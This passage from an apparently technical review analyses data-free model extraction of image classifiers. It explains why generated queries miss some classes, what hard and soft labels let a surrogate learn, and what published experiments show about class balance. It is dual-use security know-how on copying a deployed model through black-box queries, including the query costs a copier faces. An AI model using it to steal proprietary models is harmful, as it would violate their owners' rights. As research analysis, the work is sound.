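The factor s_k in front of the brackets shrinks the gradient when the surrogate gives trucks a low probability. At a probability of 0.001, the gradient is a thousandth of the expression in brackets, so any generator loss that uses the surrogate's probabilities barely pushes the generator towards trucks. A loss that uses logits avoids this shrinking, but the surrogate still hasn't learned to recognize trucks. Training has only ever lowered its truck logit, so raising that logit may not produce anything the target classifies as a truck.

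A generator rewarded for making two surrogates disagree can miss images that both get wrong in the same way. Suppose the target labels an image "truck" and both surrogates give it a 90% probability of being a car, with the same small probabilities for the other classes. Their disagreement is zero, so the generator is not rewarded for making more images like it.

The difficulty should be worst early in training. Truong and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues' claim that the generator needs gradients from the teacher at this stage, because a student with random weights gives it no useful signal. An untrained student may also be heavily skewed toward some classes. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, prove that a network can assign every input to the same class before any training. Whether it does depends on how the data are prepared and on design choices such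 as activation functions, pooling layers and depth.

However, disagreement between two surrogates could pull the generator towards neglected classes. Surrogates with different random starting weights should disagree most about the kinds of images that neither has trained on, because nothing has forced them to agree there. The limited evidence supports this argument. The two-surrogate generator of Beetham and colleagues spread its images more evenly over the classes than the Truong generator, which estimates its gradient from the target. If surrogate gradients were the main cause of the neglect, we would expect the opposite result. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test.

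The design used by Sanyal and colleagues suggests a compromise between the two views. They successfully use the surrogate's gradients to spread the images over the classes, but they first train the surrogate on a mixture of simple drawings and generated images. With grey drawings, the surrogate started with an accuracy of 44.57% on CIFAR-10. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so the surrogate must have classified some images correctly in at least five classes before it began to guide the generator. Perhaps surrogate gradients are good enough once the surrogate has been trained on some examples of most classes, and the self-sustaining neglect affects only classes that were missing from the start.

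### Why a discriminator has an easier task

Papers often call the concentration on a few classes "mode collapse", after a similar failure in GANs. However, a GAN's discriminator trains on real images, including images of whatever the generator has left out, while data-free extraction has no real images to provide that information.

A small example in *Coulomb GANs* (2017) shows how much the discriminator can and can't do with this information. Suppose the real data form two separate clusters of equal size, and the generator produces only the first. The best possible discriminator rates each point as

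$$D^{*}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{generated}}(x)}.$$

The neglected cluster contains no generated points, so the discriminator's rating there is 1, the highest possible. The generator has put all its points in the first cluster, where they are twice as dense as the real ones, so the rating there is 1/(1+2), or one third. The generator would therefore get a higher rating for points in the neglected cluster.

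The generator can still get stuck. The rating is one third throughout the first cluster, so moving a point slightly in any direction doesn't change its rating, and the gradient is zero. If a few points land just outside the cluster, the discriminator rates them as fake and training pushes them back. *Distributional Adversarial Networks* (2017) attributes this weakness to discriminators that judge one sample at a time, and proposes ones that judge a whole set together.

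Data-free extraction has the same weakness, because the disagreement loss also scores each image separately. There are no real truck images to score highly either, so the surrogate can learn about trucks only from the target's output when a query happens to land in the truck region. Truong and colleagues point to a related difference from GANs. A GAN is trained to match a fixed dataset, whereas their generator is trained to find inputs that the current surrogate gets wrong, and these keep changing.

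A copier has no real images to compare the queries with, so can't look for missing clusters the way GAN researchers do. If the service returns a probability for every class, though, the copier knows how many classes there are and can check which ones have not come up.

### Classes that are easier to generate

The target model may be part of the cause. A classifier learns some classes better than others, and a generator that depends on its output may make good images of those classes more easily.

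Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, looked for such preferences in data-free distillation on CIFAR-10. Partway through training, at epochs 90 to 100, the generated birds and frogs were fairly clear, while images of weaker classes were still abstract noise. They then separated the images into low frequencies, which make up the broad patches, and high frequencies, which make up the fine detail, including static. Images of every class relied on low frequencies for their basic content, but the weaker classes depended more on high frequencies than the preferred ones did.

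Lyu and colleagues also compared the average strength of each frequency between classes during training. From epoch 30 to epoch 290, the preferred classes came to vary more across the frequencies than the weak ones. They conclude that the generator starts with a bias towards certain classes and that training reinforces it. They attribute this to the teacher, whose accuracy differs between classes, so it guides the generator better for some classes than for others.

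The paper is inconsistent about which two classes are preferred. The text names bird and frog, but the frequency analysis lists classes 2 and 7, which are bird and horse in the standard CIFAR-10 numbering (frog is class 6). The general pattern may well hold, but the identity of the second class is uncertain.

The weak classes are 0, 1 and 3, or planes, cars and cats. Cat was also one of the two labels that CIFAR-10 networks gave to static, so a class can evidently be a common label for noise and still be hard to generate well. Covering a large share of meaningless images and being easy to generate are therefore separate advantages for a class, and both could influence a generator.

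How much of this applies to extraction is uncertain, because the experiment was white-box: the researchers had the teacher's weights. Three differences matter.

- The generator receives the class it should produce as part of its input. "Preferred" therefore means that the images of a class look clearer, not that there are more of them.
- The generator's loss rewards images that the teacher assigns to the requested class and whose internal statistics match those stored in the teacher. Someone with black-box access cannot see those statistics.
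- The generator's final loss has no term for disagreement between teacher and student, although the paper describes the general approach as a contest between them.

The last difference could even reverse the effect. In the extraction game, the surrogate should quickly learn a class that is easy to generate. Its disagreement with the target would fall there first, and the generator would gain by moving to the difficult classes. The target's unevenness probably does carry over, since a classifier's weak and strong classes exist whether or not anyone can see its weights. In extraction, no one tells the generator which class to make, so a class that is hard to produce could disappear from the queries instead of just looking noisy. This is a reasonable prediction from the study, which did not measure it.

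Batch normalisation in the generator may add to the problem. Most of these generators use it to rescale each internal feature by its average and spread over the current batch, and then apply a learned scale and shift. Shao, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, argue that this makes the generator concentrate on the dominant classes, because images of all classes share the same scale and shift even though their features differ. They therefore give each class its own values. If they are right, the argument would also apply to extraction, since the Truong generator has batch normalisation too, but this is a proposed mechanism and not a measured effect on class counts.

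### A skew without a disagreement loss

Sanyal and colleagues published one of the few before-and-after plots of how queries spread over the target's classes. They began with a generator trained to imitate drawings of overlapping triangles, rectangles and ellipses, and plotted how many of its images the target, a CIFAR-10 classifier, put in each class. Almost none fell in classes 1, 4 and 6, which are cars, deer and frogs in the standard numbering. The distribution was still skewed after further training without a term for class diversity, but close to even when the term was included.

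The generator in this plot trained against a discriminator that compared the generated images with the drawings, and it never used a disagreement loss. The plot therefore doesn't confirm that the disagreement loss causes collapse. The proof about the fixed surrogate doesn't apply either, so something else must have produced the skew.

The imbalance most likely comes from how the target labels such drawings. In a separate comparison, Sanyal and colleagues found that grey drawings were spread more evenly over the CIFAR-10 classes than coloured ones, so the choice of pictures changes the balance even without a generator. A generator that perfectly imitated an unbalanced set of drawings would reproduce its unbalanced labels, even with no mode collapse. This also explains why more training didn't help, since the discriminator rewards resemblance to the drawings and doesn't take the target's labels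 into account.

This is good evidence for the first explanation, that the target's classes take up unequal shares of the space of unnatural images, and it extends that explanation beyond static to pictures with edges and shapes. Frogs were nearly absent here but were among the clearest images in the study by Lyu and colleagues. The neglected classes therefore seem to depend on the particular target and the kind of image, so a copier could not rely on a standard list of them.

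The plot does not show how much the disagreement loss contributes to the neglect of some classes. Measuring that would require training the same starting generator against the same target twice, once with the disagreement loss and once without, and counting the target's labels throughout. If the classes that were rare at the start stayed rare in both runs, the target's uneven regions would be enough to explain the neglect. If the disagreement loss made the queries more concentrated, or made the concentration move from class to class, the argument from the fixed surrogate would matter in practice as well as in theory.

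## What a surrogate cannot learn from missing classes

When the target never predicts some of its classes for the queries, the harm to the surrogate depends mainly on whether the target returns hard or soft labels. Hard labels give the surrogate no information about those classes, while soft labels can give it quite a lot.

### Hard labels push a missing class down

A surrogate that trains on hard labels usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the target's label. As before, a_k is the surrogate's logit for class k and s_k its probability. Let y_k be 1 for the class the target chose and 0 for all others. The loss for one query is then

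$$C=-\sum_{k}y_k\ln s_k=\ln\sum_{j}e^{a_j}-\sum_{k}y_k a_k$$

and its derivative, which *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) also works out, is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_k}=s_k-y_k.$$

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. The derivative is negative (s_k − 1) for the class the target returns, so that logit rises, and positive (s_k) for every other class, so those logits fall. If the target never returns class k, then y_k is 0 for every query and every step pushes a_k down.

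The push weakens as s_k shrinks but never stops. The last layer adds a constant, the bias, to each logit, and the missing class's bias falls a little at every step. If the other logits stayed the same, this bias would fall roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long would lower it by about another 2.3 and cut the class's probability to about a tenth of what it was.

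The rest of the logit is a weighted sum of the features from the layer below. Each training step changes the missing class's weights by a negative multiple of the query's features. In the many networks whose features are never negative, this change can't raise the class's logit on any image as long as the features stay the same. Features change during training, so the logit may rise on some images, but nothing in the loss makes it rise on images of the missing class in particular.

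Some measurements come from federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data. In *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), the copies' accuracy on classes missing from their own CIFAR-10 data fell to almost zero, although the shared model had previously recognised those classes. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* that accuracy dropped markedly on all six missing classes, but came close to zero only in extreme cases. The copies often mistook images of missing classes for the most common classes.

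A model that has already learned a class may keep most of that knowledge when it is trained further without that class. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned trained classifiers on only some of their classes. In one example, accuracy on the absent classes dropped from about 23% to 3%. But the network's features still separated the absent classes, often better than before, and adding the same constant to all the absent classes' logits restored the accuracy.

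A surrogate that starts from random weights has no such knowledge to recover. Suppose the target never returns "truck" or "ship" for any query, and imagine a second target that is identical except that it swaps these two labels. Both targets return the same labels for all the queries, so the copier ends up with the same surrogate. Whenever this surrogate's label for a photograph of a truck or ship is correct for one target, it is wrong for the other. Its accuracy on these photographs, averaged over the two targets, therefore cannot exceed 50%, whatever the training method.

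### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a surrogate only ever outputs m of the K classes, and the test set has the same number of images in each class. Its accuracy is the average of its accuracies A_k on the separate classes, and A_k is zero for every class it never outputs. If M is the set of classes it does output, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\in M}A_k\;\le\;\frac{m}{K}.$$

A surrogate that outputs only three of ten classes can reach at most 30% accuracy on a balanced test set, even if it makes no mistakes on those three. On an unbalanced test set, the maximum is the share of test images that belong to the classes it outputs. For agreement with the target, the maximum is the share of test images that the target assigns to those classes. By the same reasoning, a surrogate with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten balanced classes, must output at least nine of them.

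The accuracy ceiling depends on which classes the surrogate outputs, and these may differ from the classes the queries covered. In principle, a surrogate trained on three classes could assign every unfamiliar image to a fourth class, truck, and reach 40%. Cross-entropy training discourages this because it lowers the truck logit on every query. Conversely, a class with a handful of queries may add no more accuracy than a missing class if the surrogate never learns to output it. Sanyal and colleagues warn that with hard labels, a lack of class diversity can severely harm the learning of rare classes.

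When classes are missing, the surrogate loses a larger share of the borders between pairs of classes than of the classes themselves. K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ten classes form 45. Losing one class leaves 36 pairs, losing five leaves 10, and losing seven leaves 3, a loss of 93%.

The surrogate also has to assign inputs from the missing classes to other classes. Where the target predicts "truck", the surrogate may have a border between cars and planes that doesn't exist in the target. This is a particular problem for someone using the surrogate to find inputs that fool the target, because moving an image across that border changes the surrogate's prediction but not the target's.

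### A copy that may always answer "1"

*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like an extreme case. The target was a small network that recognised MNIST digits with 98.25% accuracy, and the copier had 25,000 queries with hard labels. The baseline was DisGUIDE, the two-surrogate method from the previous section, with extra training on stored queries. Over nine runs, the surrogate's accuracy was 11.35%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.00.

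*On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) lists 1,135 ones among the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set. A surrogate that always answered "1" would therefore score exactly 11.35%, while one that always gave another digit would score between 8.92% and 10.32%. The lack of any spread in accuracy between runs is also consistent with a surrogate that always answered "1", because surrogates that had learned something would normally differ a little from run to run. Rosenthal and colleagues do not report that the surrogate always answered "1", so this remains an inference from the accuracy figures.

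They then replaced the store of old queries with one that returns equal numbers from each class and tends to keep the difficult ones. Accuracy rose to 48.58% ± 5.73. A surrogate that outputs only four classes can reach at most 42.05%, the share of the test set made up by the four most common digits, so on average the new surrogates must have output at least five classes.

This result suggests that the other digits were rare among the queries rather than absent, because the store can only balance classes that the target has returned at least once. But the generator trains against the surrogates, so better surrogates may also have led it to produce different queries.

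A rival explanation is that the optimization failed for reasons unrelated to the classes. If the training steps are too large, for example, a network can end up giving the same output for every image. It would then tend to settle on the most common label, so a constant answer of "1" is possible either way. Several details fit this explanation:

- When the target and surrogate were both LeNet, a small convolutional network, the same baseline reached 94.20%, and the balanced store made almost no difference (94.02%).
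- For the target in the 11.35% case, the baseline's accuracy first rose and then fell as the amount of training on stored queries increased, so the training schedule clearly mattered.
- The surrogate's learning rate was fixed by its architecture and the query budget. When training the targets, by contrast, the researchers would restart a run with a lower learning rate if it failed to converge.

The LeNet comparison is not conclusive, because it changed the target as well as the surrogate. The two explanations could also both be right, since training can easily get stuck on a constant answer when nearly all the labels are the same. Class imbalance is probably part of the cause, given the large gain from the balanced store, but the preference for difficult queries may also have contributed to that gain. Counting the target's labels among the stored queries would show how unbalanced they were.

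### What soft labels reveal about an absent digit

With soft labels, the derivative of the loss becomes s_k − T_k, where T_k is the target's probability for class k. Even if class k is never the target's top prediction, T_k is above zero, so training raises the surrogate's logit for k whenever s_k is below T_k. The surrogate can therefore learn something about 3s from a 2 that looks slightly like a 3.

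Hinton and colleagues tested the effect of a missing class on MNIST. They trained a large network on all 60,000 training digits and distilled it into a smaller one. With every digit in the transfer set, the small network made 74 errors on the 10,000 test digits. When they removed every 3 from the transfer set, it made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. It therefore recognised 87% of the threes without having trained on any.

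Most of the remaining errors occurred because the bias for the digit 3 was much too low. Raising it by 3.5 reduced the total to 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes. In a harsher test, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, and the correction lowered the biases of those two digits by 7.6. The table compares the accuracies with the highest accuracy possible for a surrogate that outputs only the digits in its transfer set.

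| Digits in the transfer set | Ceiling without the missing digits | Soft labels | Soft labels and corrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except 3 | 89.9% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Only 7 and 8 | 20.0% | 52.7% | 86.8% |

The surrogate's bias for 3 is too low because the transfer set contains no 3s. Training stops changing a class's bias when the surrogate's average probability for that class over the transfer set equals the target's. The target's average for 3 is very small on this set, so the surrogate learns that 3s almost never occur, even though it has also learned what they look like.

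The corrected figures are a best case, because Hinton and colleagues used the test set to choose the size of the correction, which a copier with no real images could not do. The correction also raised the number of errors on the other nine digits from 73 to 95.

The same effect probably explains the surprising SVHN result in the first section, where a surrogate trained on photographs of only five digits reached 96.1%.

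Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, found that a student learned about a class largely from the small probabilities the teacher gave that class on other classes' examples. They gave random inputs random labels from 100 classes, so that a network could only memorise them, and trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for 70% of the data. When they removed all examples of one class from the student's training data, the student still recognised most of the held-out examples of that class. When they instead kept the examples but set that class's probability to zero in the soft labels of all other classes' examples, accuracy on the class collapsed, while the other classes were almost unaffected.

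### When soft labels should fail

First, the service must return the small probabilities. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, one handwritten 2 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another 2 has these values reversed. If a service rounds to four decimal places, the two answers are identical. A service that returns only the top few classes removes the same information. When Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest entries in each soft label to zero, accuracy on held-out data fell. In cases where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher completely, removing one entry out of 100 seriously reduced it.

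The loss also has to give weight to these probabilities, but a value of 10⁻⁶ hardly affects ordinary cross-entropy. Distillation solves this with a temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 20 raises a class from one millionth of the top class's probability to about half of it. A copier can apply a temperature without the target's weights by recovering the logits from unrounded probabilities, as Truong and colleagues did. But the target's training hardly constrains its very negative logits, as Hinton and colleagues point out, so some of what the temperature amplifies may be noise.

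The queries must also share features with the missing class. Handwritten 2s, 5s and 8s contain many of the curves that make up a 3, but other images may have no features in common with the missing class. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) distilled a CIFAR-10 target using only photographs of aircraft. The target put nearly all of them in one class (the effective number of classes was about 1.3), and the student reached 11.39% accuracy, barely better than guessing, despite soft labels and a raised temperature. With the original CIFAR-10 images, it reached 95.98%.

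The aircraft photographs are also less varied than CIFAR-10, but this can't explain most of the gap. When Frank and Davis slightly altered the same photographs to move them across the target's decision boundaries into other classes, the student's accuracy rose to 88.14%. Their method requires the target's gradients, so a copier with black-box access could not use it directly.

Finally, the student needs enough soft labels to determine what the target does on inputs it has no labels for. Behrens and Zdeborová show that for a linear classifier with two classes, the student needs as many examples as the input has dimensions. Each logit gives one equation for the unknown weights. With enough independent equations, the student can recover all the weights and therefore every answer, including those for missing data. They caution that it is unclear how far such thresholds apply to deep networks.

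### Why reaching every class is not enough

A surrogate can train on many examples of every class and still put the borders in the wrong places. Suppose images lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the target switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.5. If half the queries lie below 0.1 and half above 0.9, the classes are balanced, but any border between 0.1 and 0.9 fits the hard labels. In the worst case, the surrogate mislabels 40% of the line.

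More queries below 0.1 or above 0.9 would not help locate the border. Each query in the middle of the remaining gap halves it, so ten would shrink it from 0.8 to less than 0.001. With real images, the border is a surface in thousands of dimensions, and finding one point on it doesn't determine the rest.

Frank and Davis also tried abstract computer graphics, generated by small programs called shaders, on their CIFAR-10 target. The target assigned these pictures to an effective 8.7 of the ten classes, so class coverage was not a serious problem. But the student trained on the 50,000 unaltered pictures reached only 31.84%. Combining random distortions with mixup, which blends pairs of images, raised this to 94.02%. Mixup alone gave 92.20% and distortions alone 93.37%.

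Both techniques create many new inputs for the target to label, probably including more near the borders between its classes. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from inputs near the borders and how much from greater variety within classes. With real CIFAR-10 images, the student reached 87.33% even without distortions or mixup, so the lack of variety did far more harm when the images were unnatural.

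Balancing the classes of noise images didn't make them a good transfer set. Frank and Davis repeated images from rare classes until every class that appeared had the same number. The student reached 69.24% on CIFAR-10, but only 22.09% on CIFAR-100 and 1.11% on a target that distinguishes models of aircraft. Since they had to skip classes to which the target assigned no noise images, these failures may reflect missing classes as well as repetition.

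A surrogate may locate the border between two classes exactly among generated images and still have it wrong among real ones. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the border between cats and dogs runs through the whole space of such images, but the target's training fixed the border's position only near photographs. Suppose the target answers "dog" for abstract patterns whenever some feature is above 0, but for photographs only when it is above 1. A surrogate that has seen only patterns would put the border at 0 everywhere. It would match the target on every query but mislabel every photograph with a value between 0 and 1.

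### A guarantee for real images, and why it is weak

Research on domain adaptation asks how a model trained on one kind of data will perform on another. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Applied to extraction, let R_query be the share of generated images on which surrogate and target give different top classes, and R_real the same share for real images. Then

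$$R_{\text{real}}(S)\;\le\;R_{\text{query}}(S)+D+\lambda,$$

$$D=\sup_{h,h'}\Big|\Pr_{\text{query}}[h\neq h']-\Pr_{\text{real}}[h\neq h']\Big|.$$

Here h and h′ can be any two networks with the surrogate's architecture. D is the largest amount by which the disagreement between two such networks can differ between generated and real images. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, on both kinds of image together, that any network with this architecture could achieve as a copy of the target. (*Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) gives a version in which the middle term is twice as large.)

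The proof is short when the surrogate's architecture can reproduce the target exactly, which makes λ zero. D then covers the surrogate and target as a pair, so their disagreement on real images can exceed their disagreement on generated images by at most D.

*Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) presents the original theorem for two classes, but this argument works for any number. It does require several things:

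- Some network with the surrogate's architecture must imitate the target well on both kinds of image, or λ will be large.
- The same target must label both kinds of image. This always holds in extraction, so the extra term for changed labels in a related bound that Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents is zero.
- R_query must refer to all the images the generator could produce, not just the ones the surrogate trained on. Since the generator keeps changing, it's not obvious which version of it to use.
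- Estimating D from samples requires a family of networks with finite VC dimension, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains. This is a measure of how many different labellings the family can produce.

Missing classes make D large. Suppose two networks are identical except that one mislabels everything the target calls a truck. If the target labels no query a truck, the two networks agree on every query. But they disagree on a tenth of a balanced set of real images, assuming the target labels those images correctly, so D is at least 0.1. With seven of ten classes missing, D is at least 0.7 and the bound cannot guarantee more than 30% agreement, which equals the m/K ceiling for three classes.

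But D can be close to 1 even when the queries cover every class. Large networks are so flexible that two of them could agree on all generated images and disagree on nearly all photographs. The bound then allows an error of 100%. *Transferability in Deep Learning* likewise attributes the looseness to taking the maximum over all pairs of networks, including pairs that training would be very unlikely to produce. The version in Tian's lecture replaces D with twice the total variation distance. That distance is 1 when two sets of images have no overlap, so for generated patterns and photographs the bound would allow an error rate of 2, although no error rate can exceed 1.

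The same problem arises outside extraction. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification tasks and found all of them vacuous, meaning they gave no useful guarantee. Combining them with a newer, data-dependent analysis improved them greatly. The students trained on shader pictures reached 94.02% on photographs, far better than a worst-case bound could guarantee. The bound has no term for how a network extends its decision boundaries beyond its training images, which clearly matters a great deal.

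## Experiments on class balance and surrogate accuracy

Missing classes limit how accurate a surrogate can be, but this limit doesn't show how much class balance contributes to a real surrogate's accuracy. The most convincing experiments vary the class counts while keeping the number and kind of images the same. Comparisons between whole datasets are weaker evidence, because a dataset that covers more classes usually also looks more like the target's training data.

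### Balancing noise with more noise

Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, ran the cleanest test of this kind. Their CIFAR-10 target was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with 83.03% accuracy. They trained a half-size AlexNet as the surrogate, using soft labels. To balance a transfer set, they ran images through the target one at a time and kept each image only if its predicted class had fewer than 5,000 images so far. If the first collection ran out, they filled the remaining places from a second. The balanced sets were never larger than the unbalanced set of 50,000 images.

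The target labelled 49,971 of 50,000 noise images as frogs and assigned none to six of the classes. In the table, the effective number of classes refers to the images before balancing, and the other columns give the surrogate's accuracy. Clevr consists of computer-rendered scenes, Mid-Air of simulated drone footage, and Tiny ImageNet of shrunken photographs from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Starting images | Effective number of classes | Unbalanced | Balanced with noise | Balanced with Mid-Air | Balanced with Tiny ImageNet |
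|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.0 | 14.38% | 31.03% | 38.03% | 67.29% |
| Clevr | 4.9 | 36.58% | 41.53% | 47.18% | 60.04% |
| SVHN | 4.1 | 40.46% | 46.77% | 49.65% | 64.90% |

Balancing the noise images with more noise raised accuracy by about 17 points. The type of image and the total of 50,000 stayed the same, so this is the best available estimate of the effect of balance alone. (The paper's main text gives 31.30% for this result and the supplement 31.03%, probably because someone swapped two digits.) Using noise as filler also raised accuracy for the other two collections, by 5 points for Clevr and 6 for SVHN. This is quite strong evidence that balance helps, because accuracy rose even though the added images were worse than the ones they replaced.

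Most of the jump from 14.38% to the 67.29% in the last column came from replacing noise with photographs. At most 5,000 of the "frogs" could stay in the balanced set, along with the 29 noise images from other classes, so nearly 90% of a full set would have been photographs from Tiny ImageNet. Without any balancing, Tiny ImageNet gave almost the same accuracy, 66.94%. It gave 70.58% when Nayak and colleagues balanced it with SVHN.

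Balancing the classes raised surrogate accuracy by 17 points for noise and by fewer than 4 for Tiny ImageNet. The photographs were probably spread over more classes to begin with, so switching from noise to photographs probably improved the balance as well as the images, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

The results for other targets also varied a lot. Balancing noise raised accuracy from 81.62% to 92.88% on MNIST and from 33.49% to 70.15% on Fashion-MNIST, where the unbalanced noise had no samples in the sneaker or ankle boot classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, balanced noise was still nearly useless, raising accuracy only from 2.09% to 5.40%.

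### What the balanced noise would cost in queries

The balanced transfer set was no larger than the unbalanced one, but building it took many more queries. The target labeled only one of the 50,000 noise images "cat". At that rate, finding 5,000 cats would take about 250 million queries, more than ten times the budget Truong and colleagues used to reach 88.1%. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single image, but the six classes that never appeared may have been even rarer. The extra queries don't matter to an engineer who owns the target and can run it for free, but a copier who pays per query could not afford to balance noise this way and would need a generator that can be directed toward the missing classes.

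Altering the images during training helped even more than balancing them. When Nayak and colleagues randomly rotated, flipped and rescaled the images and added noise to them, unbalanced noise reached 47.50% and balanced noise 67.40%. They suggest that this mostly benefits the classes with few images, which is plausible. However, they did not publish class counts for the altered images, and the extra variety within classes could explain the gain equally well. The result for balanced noise seems reproducible, since Frank and Davis got 69.24% four years later with a different target and their own set of alterations.

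### More classes, same number of images

Nayak and colleagues also varied the number of classes directly. They kept the transfer set at about 10,000 images and drew them from two, four, six, eight or all ten of the target's classes, once using CIFAR-10 training images and once using a mixture of SVHN and Tiny ImageNet.

| Classes in the transfer set | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
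| Ceiling if the surrogate outputs only these classes | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 19.56% | 34.50% | 46.08% | 58.94% | 71.24% |
| SVHN and Tiny ImageNet | 23.36% | 26.51% | 32.08% | 39.06% | 44.42% |

With the real training images, accuracy rose by 52 points. The test probably understates the value of coverage, because each class had about 5,000 images with two classes but only 1,000 with ten.

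The gain was only 21 points with the unrelated images. The surrogate trained on two classes scored above the 20% ceiling, so it must have recognised some images from classes the target never predicted for any query. Soft labels make this possible, as in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s, but here they made up for very little of the missing coverage.

A surrogate trained on real images from six classes reached 46.08% accuracy, slightly higher than the 44.42% reached with unrelated images covering all ten. Class coverage matters, but unsuitable images can reduce a surrogate's accuracy as much as four missing classes.

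The researchers used the Hausdorff distance to measure how far each transfer set was from the real training data, based on features from the target's last hidden layer. This distance is the largest gap between any item in one set and its nearest neighbour in the other. For the unrelated images, going from eight classes to ten left the distance at 38.65, yet accuracy rose by 5 points, which helps to separate the effect of coverage from that of similarity. The measure is crude, though, because it depends on a single worst item, so the sets could have become more similar without changing it.

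The paper gives no error bars for its CIFAR-10 results. It does give them for a smaller experiment with two-class targets, which averaged 20 runs for each of several transfer-set sizes. The balanced set did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than 5 points.

### Uneven sets that contain every class

Real queries are more likely to be spread unevenly across classes than to miss most classes entirely. Frank and Davis tested this milder problem with a ResNet-50 target that was 95.48% accurate on CIFAR-10. They made two transfer sets of 20,000 images, one with equal class counts and one with a long tail, where a few classes had many images and others had few. They repeated the comparison with the abstract shader pictures from the previous section.

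| Transfer set of 20,000 images | Long tail | Balanced | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, without mixup | 91.85% | 93.12% | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, with mixup | 94.36% | 95.07% | 0.71 |
| Shaders, without mixup | 88.93% | 90.34% | 1.41 |
| Shaders, with mixup | 91.39% | 92.32% | 0.93 |

Frank and Davis conclude from this that equal class counts are "critical for success", but a difference of about one point hardly supports such a strong claim. Mixup added more than balance did in all four comparisons. Balance would presumably matter more with a steeper tail, and the main text doesn't state how steep this one was.

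Their comparison of whole datasets also suggests that balance matters little beyond a certain point. They report relative entropy, the entropy of the target's hard labels divided by its maximum, ln K. Raising K to the power of the relative entropy gives the effective number of classes. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 target, with up to 50,000 images per set.

| Transfer set | Relative entropy | Effective number of classes | Surrogate's accuracy |
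|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of aircraft | 0.116 | 1.3 | 11.39% |
| Photographs of food | 0.711 | 5.1 | 93.24% |
| Leaves (random coloured shapes) | 0.801 | 6.3 | 92.08% |
| Shaders | 0.939 | 8.7 | 94.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 10.0 | 95.98% |

An increase from 1.3 to 5.1 effective classes coincided with a gain of 82 points, while an increase from 5.1 to 10 coincided with a gain of less than 3. Surrogates trained on the food photographs did slightly better than those trained on the Leaves images, which were more evenly spread across classes. All these surrogates were trained on soft labels with strong alterations and mixup, which probably reduced the effect of the imbalance.

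Five effective classes may not be enough for every target. When Frank and Davis replaced the target with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network with 98.14% accuracy, surrogates trained on the food photographs reached only 56.43% and those trained on the shaders 87.03%. They did not publish class counts for that network, so it is unclear whether poorer balance caused the drop. Training time probably explains part of it, because tripling the training passes over the shader images added more than 7 points for another strong target.

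Query sets with similar class balance can also produce surrogates with very different accuracy. For a target that classifies satellite images, the Leaves set and the aircraft photographs had nearly the same relative entropy (0.653 and 0.664), equivalent to an even spread over about 4.5 and 4.6 classes. The surrogate reached 98.05% accuracy with Leaves and 59.00% with the aircraft. Class balance doesn't explain this difference, though the aircraft set's smaller size could account for some of it.

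In a small test on MNIST, by contrast, unnatural images worked better than photographs. A simple digit classifier assigned shader images to every class, and the surrogate trained on them reached 92.89% accuracy. The classifier assigned CIFAR-10 photographs to only some of the classes, and surrogate accuracy was 38.78%. Natural images evidently have no inherent advantage when the target assigns them to only a few classes.

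### Equal counts with hard labels

The experiments so far used soft labels, and imbalance should do more harm with hard ones. *IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) tested this with a generator and 250,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 target with 93.85% accuracy. The generator learns only from the surrogate. One training term rewards images that the surrogate confidently assigns to a chosen class. The other, an entropy penalty, rewards high label entropy, calculated here from the surrogate's predictions.

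With the same number of generated images in each class, the surrogate reached 68.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.65% on SVHN. With unequal numbers, Zhang and colleagues tried two established loss functions that give rare classes more weight. The surrogate then reached 62.14% and 63.31% on CIFAR-10, and 82.24% and 81.58% on SVHN. Accuracy was therefore between 5 and 7 points higher with equal counts than with reweighting.

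Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they made the unequal set for this comparison, and they give no result for it without reweighting. In a separate experiment, removing the entropy penalty lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68.82% to 62.68%, which lies between the two reweighted results. Perhaps the unequal set came from the generator without its entropy penalty and reweighting made almost no difference, but this is a guess from these numbers.

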